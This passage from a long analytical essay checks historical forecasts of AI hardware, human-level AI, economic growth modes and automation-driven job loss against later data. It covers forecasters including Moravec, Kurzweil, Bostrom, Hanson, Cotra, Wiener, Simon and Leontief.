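| 24 months | 2033 |

He predicted that home computers would reach the target "before 2030", which requires a doubling every 1.8 years. This forecast allowed for much slower progress than he had just measured, even though he thought the pace might increase.

### The hardware forecast against prices in 2025

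That allowance turned out to be about right. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips in late 2025 bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations a second, where one 16-bit operation counts as 16. For $1,000 this gives

1.4 × 10¹² × 1,000 ÷ 16 ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³

The chips reached 88 per cent of Moravec's target, measured in 16-bit operations a second. But $1,000 in 1998 was worth about $2,000 in 2025, so they had already passed the target if he meant 1998 dollars.

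The yearly doubling of performance per dollar that Moravec saw in the 1990s did not last. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while their release prices doubled about every five years. These rates imply a slightly slower doubling of performance per dollar over the longer record, about every two years.

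These chips are not home computers, though. Epoch AI prices one common model, Nvidia's H100, at $26,000 without the server around it. The closest thing in a home is a gaming graphics card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, which went on sale in 2022 for $1,599 and can do roughly 165 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its peak. If a home computer with such a card counts, the forecast came true about eight years early.

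It seems reasonable to count graphics chips in a forecast about AI, because modern AI consists mostly of the multiplications they do well. However, they are fast only at doing many similar calculations at once, and Moravec himself distinguished specialized from general speed when he credited Deep Blue with 3 million MIPS at chess but only about 1,000 at anything else. The main processor of a home computer still falls short of 100 million MIPS by roughly a factor of 100.

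His forecast for memory has fared worse. He estimated that a human-like machine would need 100 million megabytes, based on one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses. He also expected computers to continue to have about one megabyte for each MIPS. The RTX 4090 has 24,000 megabytes, about a four-thousandth of his estimate. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory size and bandwidth doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, so memory has fallen further behind processing speed.

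Moravec also forecast in 1988 that a supercomputer would reach 10¹³ operations a second by 2010. In April 2004 he reported that several had already passed that speed, and that Virginia Tech had just done it with 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. The 2008 date given in Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) therefore looks too late. On Moravec's dates, the wait ratio is at most 16/22, or about 0.7.

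Timelines Wiki lists 2010 for Moravec's 1988 forecast, and Yudkowsky treats that as the date for human-level AI. On that reading the ratio is at least 38/22, or 1.7. But Moravec's own summary of that forecast gives dates only for hardware, and by the end of the 1990s he clearly expected a gap between cheap hardware and a thinking machine. In *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that robots with computers running 10¹⁴ instructions a second would start to rival human intelligence by 2050, a date still to come.

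Moravec also predicted the order in which machines would match human abilities. He compared these abilities to a landscape flooded by rising water, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the highest peaks. He was right that physical skills would take machines much longer than chess. But he placed conversation about as high as physical skills, and machines have mastered it much sooner.

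### Vinge, Bostrom, Kurzweil and Legg

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, based his forecast in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) largely on the steady growth of computer hardware. He wrote that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

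In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the brain's computing power at between 10¹⁴ and about 10¹⁷ operations a second. He took the low figure from Moravec and calculated the high one by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal. He expected the fastest computers to reach 10¹⁴ between 2004 and 2008 and 10¹⁷ between 2015 and 2024. IBM's BlueGene/L passed the lower figure in 2005 and its Summit passed the higher one in 2018, both within the periods he predicted. From his hardware forecasts, he argued that superintelligence would arrive within the first third of the 21st century, or by about 2033.

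Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had built machines to read print and recognise speech, published forecasts in three books. In the first, from 1990, he expected a computer to beat the world chess champion by 1998, which happened in 1997. He also expected a computer to pass a Turing test between 2020 and 2070. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure, and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by 2019.

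Kurzweil's forecast was wrong, judging by the same chip prices that nearly confirm Moravec's. Even in 2025, after adjusting for inflation, $1,000 bought less than a hundredth of the computing power he had forecast for 2019. If performance per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years, it will reach his figure in about 2037. Kurzweil had already moved the date to 2023 in a 2001 essay. The other dates that Timelines Wiki lists for him, 2049 and 2059, are when he expected the computing power of the whole human race to cost $1,000 and then one cent.

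Kurzweil was wrong mainly about the trend. Moravec's graph showed computing power growing faster than exponentially, and Kurzweil turned this acceleration into a general law in which the doubling time keeps shrinking. The doubling time has instead grown, from about one year in the late 1990s to about two. Despite this, he kept 2029 as the date for human-level AI in his 1999 book and in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which added 2045 for the "singularity", when machine intelligence would vastly exceed that of all humans.

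Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, had read Kurzweil and drew similar conclusions from the hardware trends. In December 2009 he wrote on his blog that 2025 was the most likely year for human-level AI. The mean of his probability distribution was 2028, and he was 90 per cent confident that human-level AI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. Few of these forecasters gave a range with a probability attached. Because Legg did, he will clearly have been wrong, or at least very unlucky, if 2036 passes without human-level AI.

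| Forecast | Target | Date | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec 1988 | 10¹³ operations a second in a supercomputer | 2010 | fulfilled early, by 2004 |
| Moravec 1998 | 10¹⁴ in a home computer | before 2030 | fulfilled early if graphics cards count |
| Moravec 1999 | robots start to rival human intelligence | 2050 | pending |
| Vinge 1993 | means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023, at most 2030 | main date expired, outer date pending |
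| Bostrom 1998 | superintelligence | about 2033 | pending |
| Kurzweil 1990 | Turing test | 2020 to 2070 | fulfilled in 2025 for five-minute tests |
| Kurzweil 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ for $1,000 | 2019 | expired |
| Kurzweil 1999 and 2005 | human-level AI | 2029 | pending |
| Kurzweil 2005 | singularity | 2045 | pending |
| Legg 2009 | human-level AI | 2025 to 2028, at most 2036 | most likely year disputed, range pending |

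Anyone who accepts Elon Musk's claim of November 2026 would count several pending forecasts as fulfilled. The forecasts' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bostrom used Moravec's estimate and Legg had read Kurzweil.

### Grading Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* also described everyday life in 2009 in detail, and several people, including Kurzweil, have since compared the description with what happened. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports Kurzweil's earlier count, in which he rated 89 of 108 predictions entirely correct and 13 essentially correct. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) assessed 147 predictions and rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong.

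Armstrong and colleagues recruited nine volunteers to grade the same chapter. They split it into 172 statements and gave each volunteer a random order in which to grade as many as they liked. Everybody graded at least ten, and one person graded them all. The volunteers could count a prediction as correct if it had come true by 2011. A separate group, from a volunteering site called Youtopia, graded more harshly, but its grading was neither blinded nor randomised.

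| Graders | Number graded | Right or nearly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count | 108 predictions | 94% | at most 6% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 predictions | 86% | 2%, and 12% partially correct |
| Nine volunteers | 531 assessments of 172 statements | 43% | 46%, and 11% unclassifiable |
| Youtopia volunteers | not given | not given | 57% |

The journalist Alex Knapp, writing in *Forbes*, also found most of the 2009 predictions wrong, according to The New Atlantis. One of them was that falling prices would spread from computers to the rest of the economy.

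Much of the disagreement is about what the words mean. Kurzweil predicted that people would commonly have personal computers embedded in their clothing and jewellery. He marked this correct because people kept phones in their shirt pockets and wore small iPods as pins. He also counted cameras and music players as portable computers, and by that definition most portable computers had no keyboard. These readings are possible, but few readers in 1999 would have pictured a phone in a pocket. Armstrong and colleagues asked their volunteers to judge whether a prediction would have been useful to someone planning ahead in 1999, which is a better test.

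Kurzweil also called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a few years, on the grounds that he had specified decades, not years. Some of his predictions required only that a technology exist. For example, he had written that there would be displays that project images directly onto the eye, and a few companies and army units had them.

Kurzweil complained that critics picked out his failures, citing one who listed five false predictions and only three accurate ones. The complaint may be fair for some of the articles, but it does not apply to the nine volunteers, because they did not choose which statements to grade.

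None of the gradings accounted for how difficult the predictions were. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The volunteers' list treated these as two statements. The first was ambitious and false, and the second would have been true if nothing had changed, so together they scored 50 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues found 42 per cent (their rounding) impressive because so many of the predictions were specific. That may be right, but nobody had asked a group of engineers in 1999 to make the same predictions, so there is no baseline for comparison.

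The book's predictions for 2019 did considerably worse. For *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), Armstrong split them into 105 statements and recruited new volunteers, who judged more than half strongly wrong. The longer period seems to have given the predictions more ways to fail. If smooth trends mainly drove events, a twenty-year forecast might have done better than a ten-year one, because short-term accidents would have averaged out.

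Armstrong and colleagues concluded that Kurzweil's model of exponential progress deserves more trust than his personal judgement, because he had graded himself so generously. His price forecast for 2019 is a reason for some caution about the model as well.

### The bet with Kapor

In 2002 Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Each put up $10,000, and the money goes to a charity the winner chooses. Kapor argued that human intelligence depends on having a body, emotions and a lifetime of experience, which a machine could not acquire from books. Kurzweil expected faster hardware and better knowledge of the brain to overcome these limits.

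Their rules are far stricter than Turing's. Three judges each interview a computer and three people, without knowing which is which. Each interview lasts two hours. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. It also has to place at least as high as two of the three people when the judges rank all four by how human they seem.

The five-minute tests that GPT-4.5 passed do not settle the bet, which remains open until the end of 2029. A judge with two hours can ask a candidate to learn a new game, return to an earlier remark or describe a small accident in detail, and a program that gets through five minutes of small talk with a student might fail at all of these. The tests do weaken Kapor's argument, though, because GPT-4.5 learned mostly from text and has no body.

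### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, found a way to forecast a transformation without estimating the brain at all. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) he fitted curves to rough estimates of world output over the past two million years. One of his fits has three periods of steady exponential growth:

| Period | Time for output to double | Speed-up over the previous period |
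|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

Another jump as large as the last, a factor of 144, would cut the doubling time from 6.3 years to about 16 days. Hanson thought the pattern weakly suggested that growth this fast might begin within the next century. He later argued that machine intelligence was the most likely cause, perhaps as emulations, which are computer copies of human brains.

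The forecast date is based on how much the economy grew in each earlier period. World output grew by a factor of a few hundred during the hunting period, and again during the farming period, before the next period began. Output has grown a little more than a hundredfold since 1820. At the present rate, it will have grown 250-fold by the late 2040s and 500-fold by the late 2060s. Counting from 1900 instead would delay both dates by about thirty years, so the method can't really give a more precise date than "this century".

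World output is still growing at only about 3 per cent a year, with no sign of a new growth period. The data also do not fit Hanson's industrial period very well. His fit gives that period a doubling time of 6.3 years, or growth of 11.6 per cent a year, and treats the present as a transition from farming towards that rate, so growth should still be rising. Actual growth reached about 5 per cent a year between 1950 and 1973 and has been slower since. The forecast remains pending until 2100.

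Two jumps are also very little evidence for a pattern. Armstrong and colleagues tested the model by imagining slightly different histories, in which a different climate confined early humans to a few regions and delayed farming, the ancient Greeks started a slow industrial revolution, or Europe had little coal. If the dates of the earlier jumps were partly accidental, they are weak evidence for the date of the next one. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, does better in this test because it is hard to imagine the past fifty years of industrial civilisation without rapid growth in computing.

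### Whether fast computers are enough

The main objection to the brain-based forecasts is that faster computers do not determine when anyone will know how to program them. McCarthy's joke about Newtons and Einsteins was an early version. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist known for his warnings about superhuman machines, develops the objection in an imaginary conversation with the Moravec of 1988, whose lines he made up. He says that the arrival of human-level AI depends on three things:

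- the computing power available, which has grown steadily
- the state of knowledge about intelligence and algorithms, which is much harder to measure
- the amount of computing power needed at each level of knowledge, about which people know almost nothing

Human-level AI becomes possible when the available computing power reaches the amount needed, which depends on the state of knowledge. Moravec extrapolated the available power and in effect fixed the amount needed at the human brain's computing rate. Yudkowsky sees no reason why the amount needed should be anywhere near that rate. People who understood little about intelligence would need far more power than a brain has, while people who understood it well could manage with much less.

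He gives two reasons why less should be enough. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do quick tasks in about 100 successive steps and compensates with vast numbers of neurons working in parallel. A computer chip can do billions of steps in succession, and a fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one more easily than the reverse. The brain also uses roughly half a million times as much energy for its computation as physics requires, which suggests that evolution did not produce a perfect design.

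Events up to about 2010 support the objection. Supercomputers reached Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2005, but nobody could program one to hold a normal conversation until roughly twenty years later.

Moravec attributed AI's earlier failures to a lack of computing power. He pointed out that the computers in AI laboratories stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, because funding fell and researchers moved to cheaper machines as prices dropped. In his view, the field had hardly begun. Chess was an exception. Companies such as IBM lent chess programmers their largest machines, and their programs kept improving while most of the field stood still. Moravec's argument explains quite well why little happened before 1990, but not the delay after 2005, when the fastest machines had the computing power he had said was needed, although AI researchers rarely got to use them.

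Recent models allow a rough check on Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations a second. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that passed Jones and Bergen's test, does about 8 × 10¹¹ operations for each word or piece of a word it produces, or about two per parameter. At ten pieces a second, which is faster than most people type, that is 8 × 10¹² operations a second, about 8 per cent of Moravec's figure. His estimate was therefore more than enough for conversation, as Yudkowsky's argument would suggest. It was also much closer than McCarthy's belief that the machines of the 1970s would be powerful enough.

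A forecaster who considered only the computing power needed to run a mind would have missed most of what was needed to create one, because training takes far more. A brain working at 10¹⁴ operations a second for thirty years would perform about 10²³ operations. OpenAI used about that many to train GPT-3 in 2020, and GPT-3 was far less capable than an educated adult. Moravec partly foresaw the demands of training in 1998, when he described factories where computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own would learn from large sets of examples and copy the results into every machine. Meta trained LLaMa-3.1-405B on about 16,000 H100 chips, and a server with eight of them can run it.

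### The reply from scaling

Defenders of the method reply that computing power became a good guide once researchers had found an approach that kept improving with more computing power. The best test is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast for Open Philanthropy, known as Bio Anchors. She updated Moravec's approach by using several biological comparisons to estimate the computing power needed to train a transformative system, and by allowing for better algorithms and higher spending. According to *Biological Anchors* (2022), she gave transformative AI a 10 per cent chance by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

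Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compared Cotra's assumptions with data up to 2025. She had been fairly accurate about spending and the price of computing, but she underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. She expected the computing needed for a given result to fall by a factor of about 1.3 each year, and the actual factor was about 3. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition and said she had spent less time on this number than on any other.

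Including growth in computing power, "effective" computing grew 10.7-fold a year. She and a later modeller, Tom Davidson, had expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of more than 200. When John Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's version of the model, the forecast date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

This partly supports Yudkowsky. The largest error was in the growth of knowledge, which he had said nobody could forecast, and he had expected human-level AI well before 2050. But he had also expected a new kind of method to make such calculations useless, and Alexander finds no sign of one so far. Better algorithms mostly multiplied the effect of computing power, which is how Cotra had treated them. The reply from scaling therefore holds for the years since about 2010, after researchers had a method that could use the power.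 It does little to defend Moravec's 1988 forecast, because he could not have known when such a method would appear.

Alexander calls Cotra's date about twenty years too late, but he is comparing it with newer forecasts, since human-level AI has not indisputably arrived. If it arrives around 2030, Kurzweil, Legg and Bostrom will have been closer than Cotra despite using much cruder calculations. Some of this would be luck, because Kurzweil was far too optimistic about prices and none of the three had a way to measure progress in algorithms.

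The forecasts also left out how much companies would be willing to spend. Moravec had rejected the idea that anyone would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to build one artificial human when there were plenty of real ones. His own remark about copying might have led him to a different conclusion, because a company that trains one machine can sell its work to millions of customers. The chips that trained LLaMa-3.1-405B were worth about $480 million at $30,000 each, the 2023 price given by Epoch AI. That is 24 times Moravec's $20 million, and the increase buys as much extra computing power as eight or nine years of falling prices.

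## Forecasts of job displacement against the employment record

An employer can buy a machine that does part of someone's work and still keep the person, so a forecaster can be right about machines and wrong about jobs. Job displacement here means workers losing their jobs or tasks to machines, whether or not they find other work. People who forecast it often merged three claims:

- machines will take over particular tasks, such as typing or adding up accounts
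- particular occupations, such as typist or bookkeeper, will shrink
- fewer people will have jobs in total

In the 1970s, long-haul driving and double-entry bookkeeping were ordinary jobs for American high school graduates. Computers then took over most routine bookkeeping but very little driving. Total American employment rose by about 60 per cent between 1975 and 2000. Nearly all the forecasters wrote about the United States, so the figures in this section are American unless otherwise stated.

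### Wiener and the RAND panel

In his 1950 book *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Norbert Wiener forecast a collapse in total employment. Wiener was an MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and animals. When he wrote, steel rolling and canning already ran largely on automatic controls. He argued that an automatic machine is economically equivalent to a slave, so anyone who competes with it must accept a slave's terms. A 2020 essay in The American Interest quotes his conclusion that the resulting unemployment would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke". He guessed that the new machines would take ten to twenty years to become established.

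About a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933. In 1969, near the end of Wiener's twenty years, the figure was 3.5 per cent. The worst year since the Second World War was 1982, at 9.7 per cent, and the worst month was April 2020, at nearly 15 per cent, because of the pandemic. The wait ratio for his forecast is at least 76/20, or 3.8. His argument also omits the fact that a worker competes with a machine only in the tasks the machine can do, which were few in 1950.

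In 1964, the median forecast of RAND's automation panel was that the automation of office work and services would displace 25 per cent of the 1964 workforce, or about 18 million people, by some year between 1974 and 1979. Only about 11 million Americans did clerical work at the time, so for the forecast to come true, machines would have had to replace all of them and another seven million people in other services.

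Clerical work grew instead, from 12 per cent of everyone employed in 1950 to 19.6 per cent, or just over 19 million workers, in 1980 (Hunt and Hunt, 1986, *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*). As a forecast of lost jobs, the panel's figure has expired, with a wait ratio of at least 62/15, or 4.1. If the panel meant only that machines would take over the main tasks of a quarter of workers, the forecast can't be checked, because nobody collected the necessary statistics.

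Gordon and Helmer report that almost all the panellists considered unemployment from automation a very serious problem. A third expected social upheaval, while most thought suitable counter-measures would prevent the worst of it. The upheaval of the late 1960s was mostly over race and the Vietnam war, and it came when jobs were unusually plentiful.

In *Science, Technology and the Automation Explosion*, the RAND mathematician Bellman (1964) predicted that automation would take over more and more routine occupations and that people would move into personal services and certain professions. This was probably the most accurate forecast RAND published that year. He was right about the direction, but he treated the change as more urgent than it turned out to be.

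### The Triple Revolution

In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum arguing that computers and self-regulating machines were breaking the link between jobs and incomes. The signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economists Gunnar Myrdal and Robert Heilbroner. Unlike Wiener, they supported their forecast with statistics:

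1. Output per hour had grown by more than 3.5 per cent a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than the post-war average, and would grow faster still.
2. Demand could not keep up. National output had to rise by $30 billion a year just to stop unemployment rising, and by another $40 billion to $60 billion to bring it down to an acceptable level.
3. Unemployment had therefore stayed at or above 5.5 per cent. The true number of people who wanted work was over eight million, twice the official count, because many had given up looking.
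4. Private industry had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs of 1957 to 1962 by its own efforts. If machines spread through services as expected, it would create no significant number in the coming years.

The first three years after the memorandum refuted most of this. Output rose by about $46 billion in 1964, $58 billion in 1965 and more than $70 billion in 1966, partly because of a tax cut and, later, war spending. Unemployment fell from 5.7 per cent in 1963 to 3.8 per cent in 1966. Private employers added more than nine million jobs between 1964 and 1969. Productivity growth then slowed from nearly 3 per cent a year before 1973 to about half that over the next two decades, although the committee's theory implied that it would speed up.

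The committee also wrote that unemployment among black Americans could not be expected to drop substantially. The rate for non-white workers fell from 10.8 per cent in 1963 to 6.4 per cent in 1969, but it stayed at about twice the white rate, the ratio the committee had reported in 1964. That ratio has changed much less since then than either rate.

The committee's members thought unemployment would be several times higher without military and space spending, which was about a tenth of national output, so they could attribute good employment figures to that spending. The Vietnam War made this hard to test in the 1960s, but by 2000 defence was only about 3 per cent of output and unemployment was 4 per cent.

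Economists at the time disagreed about the cause of unemployment. "Structuralists" blamed automation, and "expansionists" blamed weak demand, which governments could raise. A presidential commission took the expansionist side in 1966. According to The American Interest, it surveyed the 36 largest industries and found that 16 were unlikely to see any automation in the following decade. The commission also pointed out that technology was only one cause of the jump in productivity, and that the persistent unemployment had already ended.

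The structuralists had a point about men aged 25 to 54. About 97 per cent of them were working or looking for work in the early 1960s, compared with about 89 per cent in 2025. The committee had warned that the official unemployment rate leaves out people who stop looking. Factory automation is one reason for the decline, but economists also blame imports, disability, criminal records and changes in family life, and nobody has a convincing way to measure each one's share.

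Some optimists expected the extra output to let people work less. In 1967 the strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener pictured lower-middle-class Americans in 2000 working two thirds as many hours as in 1965. Average hours fell by about a tenth at most, and much of that decline came from the spread of part-time jobs.

### Simon's argument for full employment

Herbert Simon expected machines to be able to do any human work by 1985, but he still expected people to have jobs. He based his argument in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) on comparative advantage, the principle that a country can gain from trade even if it is worse at making everything.

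Suppose that in an hour a machine can process 100 invoices or give 10 haircuts, and a person can process 5 invoices or give 2 haircuts. The machine is faster at both. But in the time each takes to give a haircut, the machine could process 10 invoices and the person only 2.5, so the two produce the most if the machine does the invoices and the person cuts hair. Simon concluded that automation would change which jobs people did, and he expected a larger share of them to work face to face with other people.

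His forecast was much closer than the committee's. Employment grew from 71 million in 1965 to 107 million in 1985. Unemployment was 7.2 per cent in 1985, rather high for full employment, but it was left over from a recession and kept falling. The growth of services also fits his account.

Still, the forecast's success is weaker evidence for his argument than it seems, because he claimed that people would keep their jobs even if machines could do everything, and the machines of 1985 could do very little. The principle also depends on machines being scarce. If a firm can build a second haircutting machine for less than a barber's living costs, the barber may still have a comparative advantage in cutting hair but not earn enough to live on.

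### Leontief and Duchin's model

Wassily Leontief, who had won a Nobel prize for inventing input-output analysis, and Faye Duchin, his colleague at New York University, produced the most detailed forecast of the 1980s. An input-output table records how much each industry buys from every other. Let *A* hold the purchases needed per dollar of output, *x* the output of each industry, and *y* what final buyers want. Then

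*x* = *Ax* + *y*, so *x* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*y*

where *I* is the identity matrix. Multiplying *x* by a second table, *L*, which holds the number of workers in each occupation per dollar of output, gives employment by occupation. A bank that buys computers therefore adds jobs at the computer maker, and at the firms that supply the computer maker, while it cuts jobs among its own clerks. Further tables covered the machinery that industries buy when they grow or replace old equipment.

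To forecast, the two economists changed the entries in the tables to reflect robots, computers, computer-controlled machine tools, office equipment and teaching devices. Case studies and their own judgement supplied the changes. For word processing they assumed that:

- the machines would save 80 per cent of typing time
- 70 per cent of typists and secretaries would have one by 1990
- typists typed all the time, as did 24 per cent of secretaries, while the other secretaries typed for a fifth of their time

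For typists, the labour saved is 56 per cent (0.7 × 0.8). Secretaries spent on average about 39 per cent of their time typing (0.24 + 0.76 × 0.2), so the saving for them is about 22 per cent (0.39 × 0.7 × 0.8). Linking the machines into office networks would save more labour.

They ran four scenarios. The first kept technology at its 1980 level, the second spread computers at a moderate pace and the third spread them faster. Compared with the first scenario, the third needed over 11 million fewer workers (8.5 per cent) in 1990 and over 20 million fewer (11.7 per cent) in 2000. A Canadian model, *Some Employment, Income, and Occupational Effects of Microelectronic-Based Technical Change* (1987), projected a smaller reduction of 5 to 6 per cent by 1990.

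The figure of twenty million was not a forecast of unemployment. Hunt and Hunt point out that even the third scenario needed more workers than the country was likely to have. The fourth scenario assumed full employment, because it scaled the economy down until the number of jobs matched the number of workers. Leontief and Duchin concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000, provided the economy moved smoothly to the new technology. Only their forecast about occupations can be checked against the employment record.

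| Occupation | Forecast growth, 1982–95 | Actual growth, 1983–95 |
|---|---|---|
| Professional and technical | 58% | about 39% |
| Managers | 11% | about 60% |
| Clerical | −1% | about 12% |
| All employment | 34% | about 24% |

The forecasters expected computers to replace much of middle managers' work, but firms used the computers and hired more managers. The actual figures use somewhat different job categories and start a year later than the forecast, but neither difference could reverse this result. The forecasters were right that professional jobs would grow quickly and clerical jobs much more slowly than the rest.

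They did best on secretaries, expecting the number of secretaries and typists to fall from 4.95 million in 1982 to 4.59 million in 1995. The number of secretaries, stenographers and typists fell by about a third between 1983 and 2000, a steeper decline than they had forecast.

Allan Hunt and Timothy Hunt, economists at the Upjohn Institute in Michigan, had thought the forecast far too gloomy. They objected mainly that it left demand unchanged while office work became dramatically cheaper. They expected cheaper office work to lower prices in services and raise sales, and people with word processors to ask for more drafts, form letters and reports. An office with only one secretary would keep that secretary, however fast the typing went. They also complained that the model allowed for no productivity growth except from computers, so it predicted 46 per cent more farm workers by 1995, which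 nobody believed.

These were good objections, and clerical employment did not fall in the period. But the critics' own forecast was too high. They found it "extremely difficult to believe" that clerical jobs would grow much more slowly than average over the next decade, and those jobs grew at about half the average rate.

Clerical jobs then began to disappear. In the mid-2020s the United States had about 18 million office and administrative workers, roughly 12 per cent of all employees. The category no longer includes cashiers, and adding them brings the share to about 14 per cent. Leontief and Duchin had forecast a share of 11.4 per cent for 2000. With cashiers included, the share was still above that a quarter of a century later, though it had fallen a long way towards it.

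### Left turns and handwriting

Until about 2000, forecasters mostly judged case by case which tasks computers could do. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2000) proposed a general rule in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. They described computers as carrying out "procedural or rules-based logic", so a computer can take over a task if a programmer can write down the steps. In the version published in 2003, they sorted work into four kinds.

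| Kind of task | Examples | Expected effect of computers |
|---|---|---|
| Routine mental | calculation, record-keeping | replace workers |
| Routine manual | sorting, repetitive assembly | replace workers |
| Non-routine mental | diagnosis, legal writing, managing | make workers more productive |
| Non-routine manual | cleaning, truck driving | little effect |

The model explained the recent past well. Shifts in tasks accounted for an estimated 60 per cent of the growth in relative demand for graduates between 1970 and 1998. Much of what followed also matched the model's predictions. Clerical and production jobs shrank, while employment grew among professionals at the top of the pay scale and among carers, cleaners and cooks at the bottom.

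Autor, Levy and Murnane made their riskiest judgements in 2003, when they named driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a personal cheque as tasks that no one could reduce to rules. Handwriting was a poor choice even then, because by 1998 a neural network that Yann LeCun had helped to build was reading the amounts on several million cheques a day. Levy and Murnane returned to driving in *The New Division of Labor* (2004). They wrote that a driver turning left across oncoming traffic has to weigh so many things at once that it was hard to imagine finding rules to reproduce the decision.

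This looked sound at the time. In March 2004, the best vehicle in a Pentagon-sponsored desert race for driverless cars covered about seven of some 140 miles. Five vehicles finished the race the following year. In October 2020, Waymo opened to the public a taxi service with nobody at the wheel in a suburb of Phoenix, and by spring 2025 it was selling more than 250,000 rides a week across several cities.

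Levy and Murnane were roughly right that nobody would find the rules for driving. Engineers instead trained networks on examples, and the networks learned to recognise a cyclist or a hesitating driver without written rules. Levy and Murnane had treated a limit of hand-written programs as a limit of computers, much as Hubert Dreyfus had in 1965.

Optimists about driverless vehicles also did badly. Autor, Mindell and Reynolds (2020) noted in *2020 Final Report*, for an MIT task force on the future of work, that companies had pushed back their technology deadlines despite massive private investment. In 2018 Andrew Yang, then running for president, predicted that autonomous vehicles would put a million truck drivers out of work within a few years. About 2.2 million Americans still drove heavy trucks in 2024, and the first driverless trucks to carry paying freight in Texas started work only in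 2025. For at least twenty years, Levy and Murnane's book was a sound guide for people deciding whether to become truck drivers.

The legal writing and diagnosis in the third row of the table are now the more interesting test of the 2003 model, which implies that computers help people who do this work. Language models can draft a contract or suggest a diagnosis on their own, so replacement is at least technically possible.

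### Four forecasts of the end of work

Between 1984 and 2009 several writers made the old claim about total employment again, and most of them were vaguer about dates than Wiener.

Nils Nilsson, a leading AI researcher at SRI International, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (1984) that AI would drastically reduce the need for human toil. He thought people should welcome this because most would rather do something other than their present jobs. His main claim had no firm deadline, so it is still unresolved. Readers in 1984 could not have used it to make decisions about the next twenty years, during which employment rose by about a third.

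Jeremy Rifkin was more alarming in *The End of Work* (1995). He wrote that machines could potentially replace more than 90 million jobs in an American labour force of 124 million. "Potentially" makes this a claim about the tasks machines could do, but the title, which most readers will have remembered, is about total employment. The United States added about 12 million jobs over the next five years, and unemployment fell to its lowest level in three decades. Companies spent heavily on computers throughout those years. Computing equipment and software rose from about 8 per cent of business investment in 1950 to more than 30 per cent in 2012, with the largest jump in the 1990s.

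Marshall Brain, founder of the website HowStuffWorks, published a series of essays called *Robotic Nation* in 2003. He expected robots to spread from self-service checkouts to most ordinary jobs, and pictured more than half of American workers unemployed by 2055. This forecast will be unusually easy to check, but it is less than halfway to its deadline. Present unemployment is little evidence against it, because he expected most of the losses to come after capable humanoid robots went on sale.

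Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur, wrote in *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009) that machines would eventually do the jobs of a large part of the population, though perhaps not for many years or decades. He suggested that a radiologist might be easier to automate than a housekeeper, because the radiologist looks at images while the housekeeper has to move around a cluttered house. Software now reads many kinds of scan well, and no robot can tidy an ordinary house. But American hospitals were short of radiologists in 2025, so Ford's ranking has held for tasks but not yet for jobs.

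### How employment grew while tasks disappeared

Employment grows when output grows faster than output per worker:

growth of employment ≈ growth of output − growth of output per worker

Between 1964 and 2000, output grew by about 3.5 per cent a year and output per worker by about 1.6 per cent, so employment grew by about 1.9 per cent a year and nearly doubled. The Triple Revolution committee had expected output per worker to grow faster than output. The arithmetic does not explain why that did not happen, but it shows that the explanation lies in whatever determined the two growth rates.

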